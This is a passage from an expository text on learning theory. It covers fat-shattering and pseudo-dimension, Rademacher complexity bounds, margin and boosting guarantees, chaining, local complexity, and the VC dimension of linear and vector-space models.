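The fat-shattering dimension, which Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced to learning theory, excludes such differences by requiring a margin γ. A class fat-shatters a set of points at margin γ if there are thresholds tᵢ such that, for every pattern of yes and no answers, some function in the class satisfies f(xᵢ) ≥ tᵢ + γ where the answer is yes and f(xᵢ) ≤ tᵢ − γ where it is no. The dimension at margin γ is the size of the largest such set.

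Suppose the non-decreasing functions fat-shatter m points x₁ < … < xₘ at margin γ. Some function in the class has a yes at xᵢ and a no at the next point. Because it does not decrease,

tᵢ + γ ≤ f(xᵢ) ≤ f(xᵢ₊₁) ≤ tᵢ₊₁ − γ

so each threshold is at least 2γ higher than the one before. The outputs cannot go below 0, so a no at the first point requires t₁ ≥ γ. They cannot exceed 1 either, so a yes at the last point requires tₘ ≤ 1 − γ. The m − 1 steps of 2γ must fit between these limits:

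2γ(m − 1) ≤ 1 − 2γ

which gives m ≤ 1/(2γ). The thresholds γ, 3γ, 5γ and so on reach this limit, with outputs exactly γ above or below each of them. At a margin of 0.1 the class fat-shatters 5 points, and at 0.01 it fat-shatters 50.

*Elementos da teoria de aprendizagem de máquina supervisionada* (2019) notes that the pseudo-dimension is the largest value that the fat-shattering dimension takes over all positive margins, or infinity if there is no largest. If a class pseudo-shatters n points, 2ⁿ functions are enough to produce all the patterns. At each point, these functions take finitely many values, some above the threshold and some not, so there is a gap between the two groups. Moving the threshold to the middle of the gap leaves a positive margin on both sides. For the non-decreasing functions, that margin shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows.

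This example depends on the separate thresholds. Vapnik proposed a version of the dimension with one common threshold, which equals 1 for non-decreasing functions, since a function above t at one point is above t everywhere to the right. But a common threshold does not solve the problem in general. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues, in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability*, consider all functions on the positive integers whose value at x lies between 0 and e^(−x). Both dimensions are infinite, because any finite set of positive integers can be shattered with a low enough threshold. At a margin of 0.01, however, the class fat-shatters only three points, since the outputs range over less than 0.02 from x = 4 onwards.

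### What the fat-shattering dimension characterises

For yes/no classes, a finite VC dimension is both necessary and sufficient for uniform convergence. Alon and colleagues proved the corresponding result for functions with values between 0 and 1. The sample averages of all functions in the class converge uniformly to their true means, under every distribution, exactly when the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every positive margin, even if it grows without bound as the margin shrinks. The non-decreasing functions meet this condition because their fat-shattering dimension at margin γ is at most 1/(2γ). Their pseudo-dimension is infinite, so a finite pseudo-dimension is sufficient for uniform convergence but not necessary.

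The same condition determines which bounded classes are learnable under the absolute loss when the labels may be noisy.

What happens when the dimension is finite at a coarse margin and infinite at finer ones took longer to settle. Alon and colleagues showed that a finite dimension at margin γ gives uniform convergence to within 24γ, and Peter Bartlett and Philip Long later reduced this to any multiple of γ above 4. Aiyer and colleagues have now reached 2γ, which is the best possible. (They define the margin as the whole distance between a yes and a no, so their γ is twice the one used here.) They prove that three conditions are equivalent for a bounded class:

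- The fat-shattering dimension is finite at every margin above γ.
- With enough data, all sample averages come within any tolerance above 2γ of the true means.
- With enough data, some learner comes within any tolerance above γ of the lowest average absolute error in the class.

Long had already linked the dimension to learning at this scale in 2001, but his sample size grew as 1/ε³, where ε is the error allowed beyond γ. The new proof reduces this to 1/ε² up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best possible dependence on ε.

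Without noise, the condition is not necessary. *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* (2023) describes a class with infinite fat-shattering dimension that a learner can identify from a single example. For instance, the functions in a class can have outputs near 0 or near 1, in any pattern, with the later decimal digits of each output encoding the whole pattern. One exact output then reveals the function everywhere. A little noise in the labels destroys those digits, so the learner again has to learn the pattern point by point.

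The fat-shattering dimension can be small even if the number of parameters has no limit. *Data-dependent margin-based generalization bounds for classification* (Antos, Kégl and colleagues, 2002) studied weighted averages of any number of ramps. A ramp is a function on a line that is flat at both ends and straight in between, here with a slope of at most 2α. If the points come from an interval of length A, the class fat-shatters at most √(Aα/γ) + 1 of them at margin γ. For A = 1, α = 100 and γ = 0.01, that is 101 points. Evenly spaced points attain this worst case. For 1,000 random points drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Antos and colleagues found a dimension about 20% below the worst case when α/γ was large. It was lower still for points clustered in two places.

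### Tuning an algorithm's settings from past problems

The pseudo-dimension remains in use despite this weakness, partly because a single number is easier to bound than a quantity that changes with the margin. One current application is hyperparameter tuning. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as the penalty α in ridge regression, which fits weights θ by minimising

‖Aθ − b‖² + α‖θ‖²

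where A holds the inputs and b the labels. A large α keeps the weights small. People often choose it by trying a grid of values, which by itself gives no guarantee for the values between grid points or for the next dataset.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, study the case where someone has to solve many similar problems and wants one setting for all of them. A whole past problem, with its own training and validation data, now counts as one example x. Each setting α defines a function ℓ_α(x), the loss that results from training with α on problem x. These functions form the model class, and tuning means choosing the α with the lowest average loss on the past problems. If the losses lie between −H and H, a theorem of Pollard's guarantees that

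n = O( (H²/ε²) · (D + ln(1/δ)) )

past problems are enough to come within ε of the best setting's average loss on new problems, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here D is the pseudo-dimension of the class, and O(…) means "at most a constant times".

To bound D, Nguyen and Nguyen assume that, for every problem, the training objective is a piecewise polynomial in the settings and the weights. Specifically, M polynomial boundaries divide the space into at most T pieces, on each of which the objective is a polynomial, and all these polynomials have degree at most Δ. The same M, T and Δ must hold for every problem, and the settings and weights must stay within fixed ranges. For p settings and q weights, if the training objective itself is the loss, they obtain

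D = O( p ln T + pq ln(M + q) + pq ln Δ )

The proof resembles the argument for |x − c| above. For a fixed problem and threshold t, the loss is at least t exactly when the training objective is at least t for every choice of weights. Eliminating the weights from this polynomial condition leaves polynomials in the settings alone. Their zero sets divide the space of settings into cells, and whether the loss is at least t doesn't change within a cell. Pseudo-shattering n problems requires at least 2ⁿ cells, but the number of cells grows only like a polynomial in n of degree p, which limits n.

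The earlier analysis in *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks* (2025) covered only a single hyperparameter. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, extended the theory to several, but their bound is weaker than the new one, with a p²q ln Δ term instead of pq ln Δ.

This class has p parameters, but the bound also grows with the number of weights q, even though training chooses the weights afresh for each problem. Nguyen and Nguyen show that this growth does occur for some objectives, by constructing ones for which D is at least a constant times pq ln(1 + M/q). They also construct a simpler family whose pseudo-dimension is at least of order p ln T. Suppose there is one setting α between 0 and 7, and three problems whose losses are half the first, second and third binary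 digits of the integer nearest to α. With every threshold at 1/4, the eight integers from 0 to 7 give all eight patterns of losses above and below the thresholds. The sine family uses the same trick, but here the limit on the number of pieces also limits how many digits α can encode.

In practice, people usually judge a setting on validation data rather than by the training objective. The bound for this case contains q² where the previous one has q. It also requires the validation loss to be piecewise polynomial and assumes that a training minimiser exists. If there are several minimisers, the one with the lowest validation loss counts. Ridge regression has one piece, no boundaries and degree 3, so for one penalty and q weights the bound on D is of order q² ln q. Nguyen and Nguyen leave open the best possible lower bound for validation tuning.

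Pollard's guarantee also assumes that past and future problems come independently from the same distribution, and that the search finds the setting with the lowest average loss on the past problems, though a coarse grid may miss that setting.

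## What does Rademacher complexity measure?

The VC dimension and the pseudo-dimension of a class are the same for every dataset. Rademacher complexity also depends on the inputs. For a class F and a sample S of inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the empirical Rademacher complexity is the best correlation with coin-flip signs σ₁, …, σₙ, averaged over all 2ⁿ sign patterns:

Rad(F, S) = average over signs of [ max over f in F of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

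The expected Rademacher complexity, Radₙ(F), is the average of Rad(F, S) over samples of n inputs from the input distribution.

For a classifier with outputs +1 and −1, the correlation with the coin flips equals 1 minus twice its error rate in predicting them. The complexity therefore measures how well the class can fit random labels. A class with only one function matches half the flips on average, so its complexity is 0. A class that shatters the sample can fit every pattern of flips, so its complexity is 1. At a complexity of 0.2, the best function for each set of flips matches 60% of them on average.

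### Thresholds on three points

A threshold classifier on a line outputs +1 at or above a threshold t and −1 below it. On three distinct points, it can produce the labellings +++, −++, −−+ and −−−. If the coin flips give one of these four patterns, the best correlation is 1. For each of the other four patterns, the best threshold gets two signs right and one wrong, which gives a correlation of 1/3. If the three points are identical, the classifier can produce only +++ and −−−.

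| Coin flips | Best correlation, distinct points | Best correlation, identical points |
|---|---|---|
| +++ | 1 | 1 |
| −++ | 1 | 1/3 |
| −−+ | 1 | 1/3 |
| −−− | 1 | 1 |
| ++− | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| +−+ | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| +−− | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −+− | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The class has VC dimension 1 in both cases, but it fits noise better when the points differ. For large n, its Rademacher complexity is about 1.6/√n on distinct points and 0.8/√n on identical ones. With 1,000 points, that is about 0.05 and 0.025.

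### Three conventions

Published values of Rademacher complexity are not always comparable, because papers define it differently. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) multiplies the correlation by 2 and takes its absolute value before maximising. *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers* (Koltchinskii and Panchenko, 2002) takes the absolute value but leaves out the 2. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) does neither, like the definition above. For thresholds on three distinct points, these definitions give 5/3, 5/6 and 2/3 respectively.

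The absolute value makes no difference if the class contains −f for every f in it, but it can matter otherwise. For example, the class containing only f(x) = 1 has complexity 0 without the absolute value and about 0.8/√n with it. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) used a computer to check the theory's main proofs. They keep both versions and prove lemmas for moving between them.

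### From coin flips to the generalisation gap

An argument called symmetrisation connects the random signs to the generalisation gap. Here ℓ_f(z) denotes the loss of f on an example z = (x, y), and L is the class of all these loss functions. The aim is to bound the average, over training samples, of the largest gap R(f) − Remp(f) in the class.

As in the proof of the VC bound, we introduce a ghost sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ. The risk of f is its average loss on the ghost sample, averaged over all possible ghost samples. If we now choose the worst f separately for each ghost sample, the result can only go up, so the average largest gap is at most the average of

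max over f of (1/n) · Σ ( ℓ_f(z′ᵢ) − ℓ_f(zᵢ) )

Since zᵢ and z′ᵢ come independently from the same distribution, swapping them leaves this average unchanged. A swap reverses the sign of the i-th term. We can therefore flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap it, which puts a random sign σᵢ in front of each term. Finally, we maximise the ghost half and the real half separately, which again can only increase the total. Each half contributes Radₙ(L), so

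average of max (R(f) − Remp(f)) ≤ 2 · Radₙ(L)

For classification, the 0/1 loss equals (1 − y·f(x))/2. The division by 2 halves the complexity, and multiplying a random sign by a label gives another random sign, so 2·Radₙ(L) = Radₙ(F). Changing one training example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to any quantity with this property, then limits how far the largest gap can rise above its average. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

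R(f) ≤ Remp(f) + Radₙ(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For thresholds with 1,000 distinct inputs and δ = 0.05, the Rademacher bound adds 8.8 percentage points to the training error. The VC bound adds 31.4 points, partly because its proof has cruder constants. If all the inputs are identical, the Rademacher bound adds 6.4 points and the VC bound stays the same.

Radₙ(F) depends on the unknown input distribution, but the sample gives a good estimate of it. A result of Bartlett and Mendelson implies that, for a class with outputs between −1 and 1 and n = 1,000, the empirical complexity is within 0.086 of the expected complexity with 95% probability. Even a single draw of the signs gives an estimate, although finding the best function for those signs can be hard.

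The bound is also close to the best possible for uniform convergence. Bartlett and colleagues state the result for losses between 0 and 1, with absolute values in the complexity as well as in the deviation:

½·Radₙ(L) − √( ln 2 / 2n ) ≤ average of max |R(f) − Remp(f)| ≤ 2·Radₙ(L)

The left side needs the subtracted term because, for a loss that always equals 1, the risk and empirical risk are always equal but the complexity with the absolute value is about 0.8/√n. The largest deviation stays within ε of its average with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−2ε²n). Under any given distribution, uniform convergence therefore holds exactly when the Rademacher complexity of the losses tends to zero. The corresponding condition for uniform convergence over all distributions at once is finite VC dimension.

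### Finite sets and the VC dimension

Few classes allow an exact calculation like the one for thresholds, so in practice people bound the complexity with a handful of rules. Massart's lemma covers finite sets. If the functions produce only N different lists of outputs on the sample, and the squares of the outputs in each list add up to at most M², then

Rad(F, S) ≤ M · √(2 ln N) / n

To prove it, take any λ > 0. If S is the largest of the sums Σ σᵢaᵢ, then exp(λS) is at most the total of the N exponentials exp(λ Σ σᵢaᵢ), one for each list a. The average of exp(λσᵢaᵢ) over the two signs is at most exp(λ²aᵢ²/2), so each of the N exponentials averages at most exp(λ²M²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the average of S is at most (ln N)/λ + λM²/2, which equals M·√(2 ln N) when λ = √(2 ln N)/M.

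When the outputs lie between −1 and 1, M is at most √n and the bound becomes √(2 ln N / n). For the sine family sign(sin(ωx)), if every input is 1, 2, 3 or 4, N is at most 16, so the complexity at n = 1,000 is at most 0.075. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the complexity stays at 1.

For classifiers, N is at most the growth function Π(n), which the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits to (en/D)^D. For n ≥ D this gives

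Radₙ(F) ≤ √( 2D ln(en/D) / n )

For rectangles at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the Rademacher bound adds 9.6 percentage points to the training error, compared with 18.3 for the VC bound. The Rademacher bound can be even smaller, because Massart's lemma depends only on the number of labellings that rectangles can produce on the actual sample.

For some distributions, the VC dimension determines the complexity up to a constant. Suppose the class has VC dimension D, the inputs are uniform on D points that it shatters, and n is much larger than D. Each point then appears about n/D times, and the absolute value of the sum of its coin flips is about 0.8·√(n/D) on average. The class can match the majority sign at every point, so its complexity is about 0.8·√(D/n). The upper bound has an extra logarithmic factor, which a finer argument removes.

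### Lipschitz losses and margins

When a model outputs numbers, its loss class can look quite different from the model class. The contraction lemma relates the two. If changing a prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most K times that amount, the loss is Lipschitz with constant K, and

Rad(L, S) ≤ K · Rad(F, S)

The proof replaces the loss by K times the prediction, one example at a time. We first fix all the signs except the last. Averaging over the last sign means choosing two functions, f for +1 and g for −1, and the last example contributes the difference between their losses. This difference is at most K·|f(xₙ) − g(xₙ)|. We can drop the absolute value because exchanging f and g affects nothing else. This leaves the average for a class in which the last example contributes K·f(xₙ) instead of its loss. Repeating this for every example gives the lemma. In the version with absolute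 values, the constant is 2K and the loss must be 0 when the prediction is 0.

The absolute loss, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) and the logistic loss all have Lipschitz constant K = 1. The last two are commonly used to train classifiers. The 0/1 loss is not Lipschitz in the score f(x), because it jumps when the score crosses zero.

The margin bound gets around the jump. The margin of an example is y·f(x), which is positive when the sign of the score is correct. Choose a margin γ > 0 and replace the 0/1 loss with a ramp that equals 1 for margins up to 0, falls in a straight line, and equals 0 from γ onwards. The ramp is never below the 0/1 loss, and its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ. Symmetrisation and contraction then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

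error rate of f ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + (2/γ)·Radₙ(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

A larger margin γ shrinks the complexity term but counts more training examples as errors. This version of the bound holds only if γ is fixed before seeing the data. Koltchinskii and Panchenko's version allows any γ between 0 and 1 to be chosen afterwards, but it doubles the complexity term and adds √(ln log₂(2/γ) / n).

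### Voting methods

Margins matter most for classifiers that take a weighted vote of many simple classifiers. A *decision stump* on a line is a threshold classifier that can assign +1 to either side of its threshold. A weighted vote of T stumps can change sign T times if T is odd, so such votes shatter any T + 1 distinct points. The VC dimension therefore grows with the number of stumps, and is infinite if that number is unlimited.

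The convex hull of a class has the same Rademacher complexity as the class itself. The hull consists of all weighted averages of the class's functions, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The correlation of a weighted average with the coin flips is the weighted average of the individual correlations, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

This makes the margin bound independent of the number of voters. On 100,000 distinct points, stumps produce 200,000 labellings, and Massart's lemma limits their Rademacher complexity to 0.0156. If every training example has a margin of at least 0.5, the bound on the error rate is 6.6%, whether the vote combines ten stumps or ten million, but at a margin of 0.1 it rises to 31.6%. A vote with many close decisions can get a poor guarantee even if it makes no training errors.

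AdaBoost, developed by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire in the 1990s, builds such votes. It starts with equal weights on all training examples. In each round, a weak learner returns a classifier whose weighted error is at most 1/2 − γ, slightly better than guessing, and AdaBoost then raises the weights of the examples that classifier got wrong. Classifiers with lower weighted error count more in the final vote. After ln(n)/γ² rounds, every training example has a margin above γ/2. With γ = 0.1 and 100,000 examples, that takes 1,152 rounds.

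Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, settled how its error depends on these quantities. If the weak learner picks from a class of VC dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate is at most a constant times

d·ln(nγ²/d) / (nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n

An earlier lower bound matches this upper bound up to constants over a wide range of d, γ and n. The previous best upper bound, from *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025), had reduced the gap from a logarithmic factor to a doubly logarithmic one.

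The central step of the proof uses convex-hull invariance. Suppose that on k training points, votes can produce every pattern in which some chosen points have margin above γ and the rest have margin at most 0. Then for every pattern of coin flips, some vote has margin at least γ/2 above the midpoint γ/2 at each point that flips heads, and at least γ/2 below it at each point that flips tails. The midpoints cancel when we average over the flips, so the votes have complexity at least γ/2 on these points. By convex-hull invariance, they have the same complexity as the base class, which is at most a constant times √(d/k), so k is at most a constant times d/γ². At margin γ, votes therefore behave like a class of dimension d/γ², however many voters they combine. Høgsgaard reports that the proof idea arose in exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5.

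AdaBoost is not the best possible boosting algorithm. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) points to others that avoid the factor ln(nγ²/d).

Decision trees combine classifiers by logical rules instead of votes. Bartlett and Mendelson analyze them with Gaussian complexity, which replaces the random signs in Rademacher complexity with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The two measures agree up to a constant in one direction and a factor of order ln n in the other, but comparison theorems for normal variables apply to the Gaussian version. These theorems imply that the Gaussian complexity of a fixed logical function of k classifiers is at most twice the sum of the classifiers' separate Gaussian complexities. For a tree, each leaf adds a penalty no larger than the share of training examples it classifies correctly,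 so leaves that few examples reach add little.

### Dudley's integral

Massart's lemma requires finitely many lists of outputs, so for a class with infinitely many, we apply it to a finite cover of the class. Let N(ε) be the covering number, with distance now measured as the root-mean-square difference on the sample. The complexity is then at most ε plus a term of order √(ln N(ε) / n).

This is wasteful, because it charges the full price for choosing between functions that are almost the same. Chaining uses a series of covers instead, each with half the radius of the one before. It reaches f through a chain of approximations, from a coarse one to ever finer ones. The finer covers contain more functions, but successive approximations differ by less, and Massart's lemma charges in proportion to the size of the difference. Adding up the steps gives Dudley's integral. In the version that Sonoda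 and colleagues checked by computer,

Rad(F, S) ≤ 4ε + (12/√n) · ∫ √(ln N(u)) du

where u runs from ε to c/2, and c is the largest root-mean-square output in the class.

Dudley's integral improves greatly on a single cover for the non-decreasing functions from the line to [0, 1], which have infinite pseudo-dimension. Their ln N(u) grows like 1/u, so a single cover gives a complexity of order n^(−1/3) at best. Dudley's integral gives order 1/√n, because the square root of 1/u has a finite integral down to zero. For a class of VC dimension D, ln N(u) is about D·ln(1/u), whose square root also has a finite integral. This is the finer argument that removes the logarithm from the bound above and leaves √(D/n). The same argument works for a finite pseudo-dimension.

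Rademacher complexity can shrink more slowly than 1/√n when the fat-shattering dimension grows quickly as the margin γ shrinks. If the dimension grows like γ^(−p), Bartlett and Mendelson obtain a complexity of order 1/√n for p below 2 and n^(−1/p) for p above 2. At p = 4, halving the complexity takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times at the 1/√n rate.

*Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) also reduces the leading term from 4ε to ε, with a chaining bound that uses only covers of radius above ε. No bound of this kind can have a smaller leading term, because the class of all functions with values ε and −ε has complexity ε on distinct points, even though the zero function alone covers it at radius ε.

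### When the error falls faster than 1/√n

Even a class of two functions with different losses has a Rademacher complexity of order 1/√n, so a bound based on the complexity of the whole class cannot shrink faster than that. Local Rademacher complexity measures only the functions near f*, the function in the class with the lowest risk, because the learner usually ends up near f* and functions far from it are then irrelevant.

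Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, explains the gain with a simplified case. Let e be the excess risk R(f̂) − R(f*). Since f̂ has the lowest empirical risk, e is at most the amount by which the sample misjudges the difference in loss between f̂ and f*. If f̂ did not depend on the sample, this amount would be about s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the difference. Treating s as a constant gives the usual 1/√n. Now suppose that functions with low excess risk also have losses close to those of f*, in the sense that

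s² ≤ B · e

for some constant B. This is the Bernstein condition. Then e is at most about √(Be/n), and solving for e gives B/n.

In reality f̂ depends on the sample, so the argument needs a bound for all functions near f*. Take the loss differences ℓ_f − ℓ_f* whose root-mean-square size is at most r. Their Rademacher complexity is the local complexity at radius r. The critical radius is the smallest r at which the local complexity is at most r². Under the Bernstein condition and for bounded losses, the excess risk is at most a constant times r² + ln(1/δ)/n at this radius. (The full theorem first enlarges the class slightly by adding scaled-down copies of its functions.)

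For smooth losses, van der Laan's estimates give the following rates, leaving out constants.

| Class | Local complexity at radius r | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-dimension D | r·√(D ln(1/r) / n) | D ln(n/D) / n |
| Functions on an interval with two bounded derivatives | r^(3/4) / √n | n^(−4/5) |
| Non-decreasing functions on an interval | r^(1/2) / √n | n^(−2/3) |

With a million examples, 1/√n is 0.001 and n^(−2/3) is 0.0001.

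The Bernstein condition holds for the squared loss when the outputs are bounded and the class is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members). It also holds for any loss between 0 and 1 if some function in the class has zero risk, because the variance of such a loss never exceeds its mean. This is why error-free classification has the rate D/n, up to logarithmic factors.

With noisy labels the condition can fail. The construction behind the √(D/n) lower bound for the VC dimension draws the labels at each point from a coin with a bias of about √(D/n). Predicting the less likely label at a point changes the loss by 1 on every example there, but raises the risk only in proportion to the bias. B would therefore have to be about √(n/D), which grows with the sample, and B·D/n would again be about √(D/n). In practice, classification problems fall between these extremes, depending on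 how often the probability of a positive label is close to 1/2.

Another version of the bound requires only bounded losses but weights the training error more heavily. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson show that, for a class of VC dimension D and any K > 1, the risk is at most K/(K − 1) times the training error plus a term of order K·D·ln(n/D)/n. With K = 2, a training error of 10% puts the bound above 20%, so the faster rate helps only when the training error is close to zero.

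Later work applies the method to current models. *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions* (2026) relaxes the Bernstein condition by a fixed amount ρ, to s² ≤ B·e + ρ, and carries ρ through the proof to bound the error of flow matching, a way of training generative models. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses local complexity to bound the excess risk of low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a large model by training only a low-rank correction to its weights.

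## When do the measures agree with the parameter count in linear models?

A linear model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds the results, giving f(x) = w·x. With a constant term b, it becomes f(x) = w·x + b and has d + 1 parameters. The corresponding classifier outputs + where f(x) is positive and − elsewhere. The VC dimension and pseudo-dimension of these models equal the parameter count. Whether their Rademacher complexity grows with d depends on how the weights are limited.

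### Linear classifiers

Without a constant term, the VC dimension is d. The class shatters the d inputs e₁, …, e_d, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The output at eᵢ is the weight wᵢ, so we can produce any labelling by setting each weight to 1 or −1.

The class cannot shatter d + 1 points, because d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are always linearly dependent. That is, there are numbers cᵢ, not all zero, with c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … = 0. We can multiply them all by −1 if necessary, so assume at least one is positive. Suppose some w gives + to exactly the points with positive cᵢ. Then cᵢ(w·xᵢ) is positive for these points and never negative for the others, so the sum over all the points is positive. But this sum equals w·0 = 0, a contradiction.

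With a constant term b, the VC dimension is d + 1. The class now shatters e₁, …, e_d together with the origin. We set each weight wᵢ to 1 or −1 as before, and set b to ½ or −½ to match the label of the origin. The output at eᵢ is wᵢ + b, which has the same sign as wᵢ.

The upper half of the proof uses Radon's theorem. Any d + 2 points in d dimensions split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, so that some point is a weighted average of both groups. Dekel and Miao (2011), in *Growth Function and VC-dimension*, prove it by looking for numbers αᵢ that satisfy

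Σ αᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σ αᵢ = 0

These are d + 1 equations in d + 2 unknowns, so they have a solution in which not every αᵢ is zero. The points with negative αᵢ form one group and the rest form the other. If we move the negative terms of the first equation to the other side and divide by the sum of the positive αᵢ, we find that a weighted average of one group equals a weighted average of the other.

No linear classifier can label every point in one group + and every point in the other −. To do so, w·x + b would have to be positive at every point of the first group, and therefore at every weighted average of those points. It would also have to be zero or negative at every point of the second group, and therefore at every weighted average of those. The shared point is a weighted average of each group, so w·x + b would have to be both positive and not positive there, which is impossible.

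The diagonals of the unit square pair its corners as (0, 0) with (1, 1) and (1, 0) with (0, 1). Both pairs have the midpoint (½, ½), so no straight line separates them.

### Any fixed set of functions

The linear-dependence argument also covers curved models, as long as the parameters only multiply fixed functions. Such a model has the form a₁f₁(x) + … + a_k f_k(x), where the functions f₁, …, f_k are fixed in advance and the coefficients are adjustable. All functions of this form make up a vector space, so sums and multiples of them stay in the class. The space has dimension k if none of the fᵢ is a linear combination of the others.

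Johnson (2013), in *Some new maximum VC classes*, credits the general theorem to Richard Dudley. For any fixed function f₀ and any k-dimensional vector space of real-valued functions, the classifiers that output + where f₀(x) + f(x) > 0, for f in the space, have VC dimension k.

For the lower bound, each input x gives a list of k values, f₁(x), …, f_k(x). If these lists spanned fewer than k dimensions, some nontrivial linear combination of the functions would be zero everywhere, which we have ruled out. So there are k inputs whose lists are linearly independent. We can choose f to take any values at those inputs, so f₀ + f can take any signs there.

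For the upper half, the lists at any k + 1 inputs are linearly dependent, so there are numbers cᵢ, not all zero, for which Σ cᵢf(xᵢ) = 0 for every f in the space. Then

Σ cᵢ(f₀(xᵢ) + f(xᵢ)) = Σ cᵢf₀(xᵢ)

and the right-hand side is the same for every f. Reverse all the cᵢ if necessary to make it zero or negative, and if it is zero, to make at least one cᵢ positive. If some f gave + to exactly the points with positive cᵢ, no term on the left would be negative, and the terms with positive cᵢ would be above zero. The two sides could not be equal.

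To find the pseudo-dimension, we apply the theorem to pairs (x, t) with f₀(x, t) = −t, since f(x) is above t exactly when f(x) − t is positive. A vector space of functions therefore has a pseudo-dimension equal to its algebraic dimension. For linear regression on d inputs, this gives d. *Algorithmic Guarantees for Distilling Supervised and Offline RL Datasets* (Gupta, Saket and Raghuveer, 2025) lists this case among its tools. Polynomials of degree k in one input have pseudo-dimension k + 1. Cubic polynomials in ten inputs have 286 coefficients and pseudo-dimension 286.

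Johnson uses the theorem to find the VC dimension of disks in the plane. A point (x, y) lies inside a disk when −x² − y² + a₁ + a₂x + a₃y is positive, where the coefficients depend on the disk's centre and radius. With f₀ = −x² − y², the adjustable part has dimension 3, so the VC dimension is 3, which is again the number of parameters. Disks also reach the limit in the Sauer–Shelah lemma on almost any set of points, so they can pick out 26 of the 32 subsets of almost any five points. Johnson proves the same for any combination of analytic functions (functions that equal their Taylor series around each point), provided that f₀ is not one of the combinations.

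The agreement requires the functions to be fixed in advance and linearly independent. Weighted sums of a constant and the sines and cosines with frequencies 1, 2, …, N have 2N + 1 coefficients and pseudo-dimension 2N + 1. The family sign(sin(ωx)) has only one parameter, but its VC dimension is infinite because the frequency is adjustable. The sines in this family don't form a vector space, since the sum of two sines with different frequencies is not another sine. Without independence, the parameter count can exceed the dimension. For example, the three-layer linear network has 1,101,000 weights, but the functions it represents form a vector space of dimension 100, so its pseudo-dimension is 100.

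### Two limits, two Rademacher bounds

Limiting the length of the weight vector leaves the VC dimension of a linear classifier at d, because multiplying all the weights by 0.01 doesn't change the sign of any output. The pseudo-dimension also stays at d. The Rademacher complexity is proportional to the limit, so making the limit 100 times smaller divides it by 100. Without a limit, the Rademacher complexity of linear functions is infinite, because scaling up the weights increases any positive correlation with the random coin-flip labels.

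Suppose the weight vector has length at most B. For given signs σᵢ, the sum Σ σᵢ(w·xᵢ) equals w·v, where v = Σ σᵢxᵢ. It is largest when w points in the direction of v, and its value is then B times the length of v. The squared length of v is

|v|² = Σ |xᵢ|² + (terms σᵢσⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ with i ≠ j)

The cross terms average to zero over the coin flips, so the average of |v|² is the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs. If every input has length at most R, this sum is at most nR². The average length of v is never more than the square root of its average squared length, and dividing by n gives

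Rad(F, S) ≤ BR/√n

The bound does not depend on the number of inputs d, and it is nearly exact. In *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) prove a lower bound that equals BR/√(2n) when every input vector has length R.

We could instead limit the outputs, by requiring that f(x)² averages at most 1 over the input distribution. Assume that no input is a combination of the others. We can then change coordinates so that the new inputs z₁, …, z_d each have mean square 1 and the product of any two averages zero. In these coordinates, the mean square of a function u·z is the squared length of u, so the limit on the outputs is a limit of 1 on the length of u. The average squared length of z is d. The same calculation, now averaged over samples as well as signs, gives

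Radₙ(F) ≤ √(d/n)

This bound grows with the parameter count d. With d = 1,000,000 and n = 10,000, it equals 10, while the bound for weight vectors of limited length is 0.1 if BR = 10.

The complexity can exceed 1 when there are more input variables than examples, because a function can then be large on the sample and small almost everywhere else. Limiting the mean square on the sample instead would keep the complexity from exceeding 1. It would still equal 1 if the sample's input vectors were linearly independent, because a linear function could then match any coin flips exactly.

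Despite the hundredfold difference, a length limit is not always useful. If the million inputs are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1, then R is about 1,000, so BR = 10 requires B = 0.01, and the functions in the class have a root-mean-square output of at most 0.01. This is the class with mean square output at most 1, scaled down by a factor of 100, and its complexity is smaller by the same factor. The limit helps if the inputs vary mostly in a few directions. A weight vector of length B along a direction that contains nearly all the variation produces outputs of size around BR = 10, large enough to fit labels of ordinary size. Learning still requires a good predictor among the functions with small weights, which the bound does not guarantee.

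### Limiting the absolute sum

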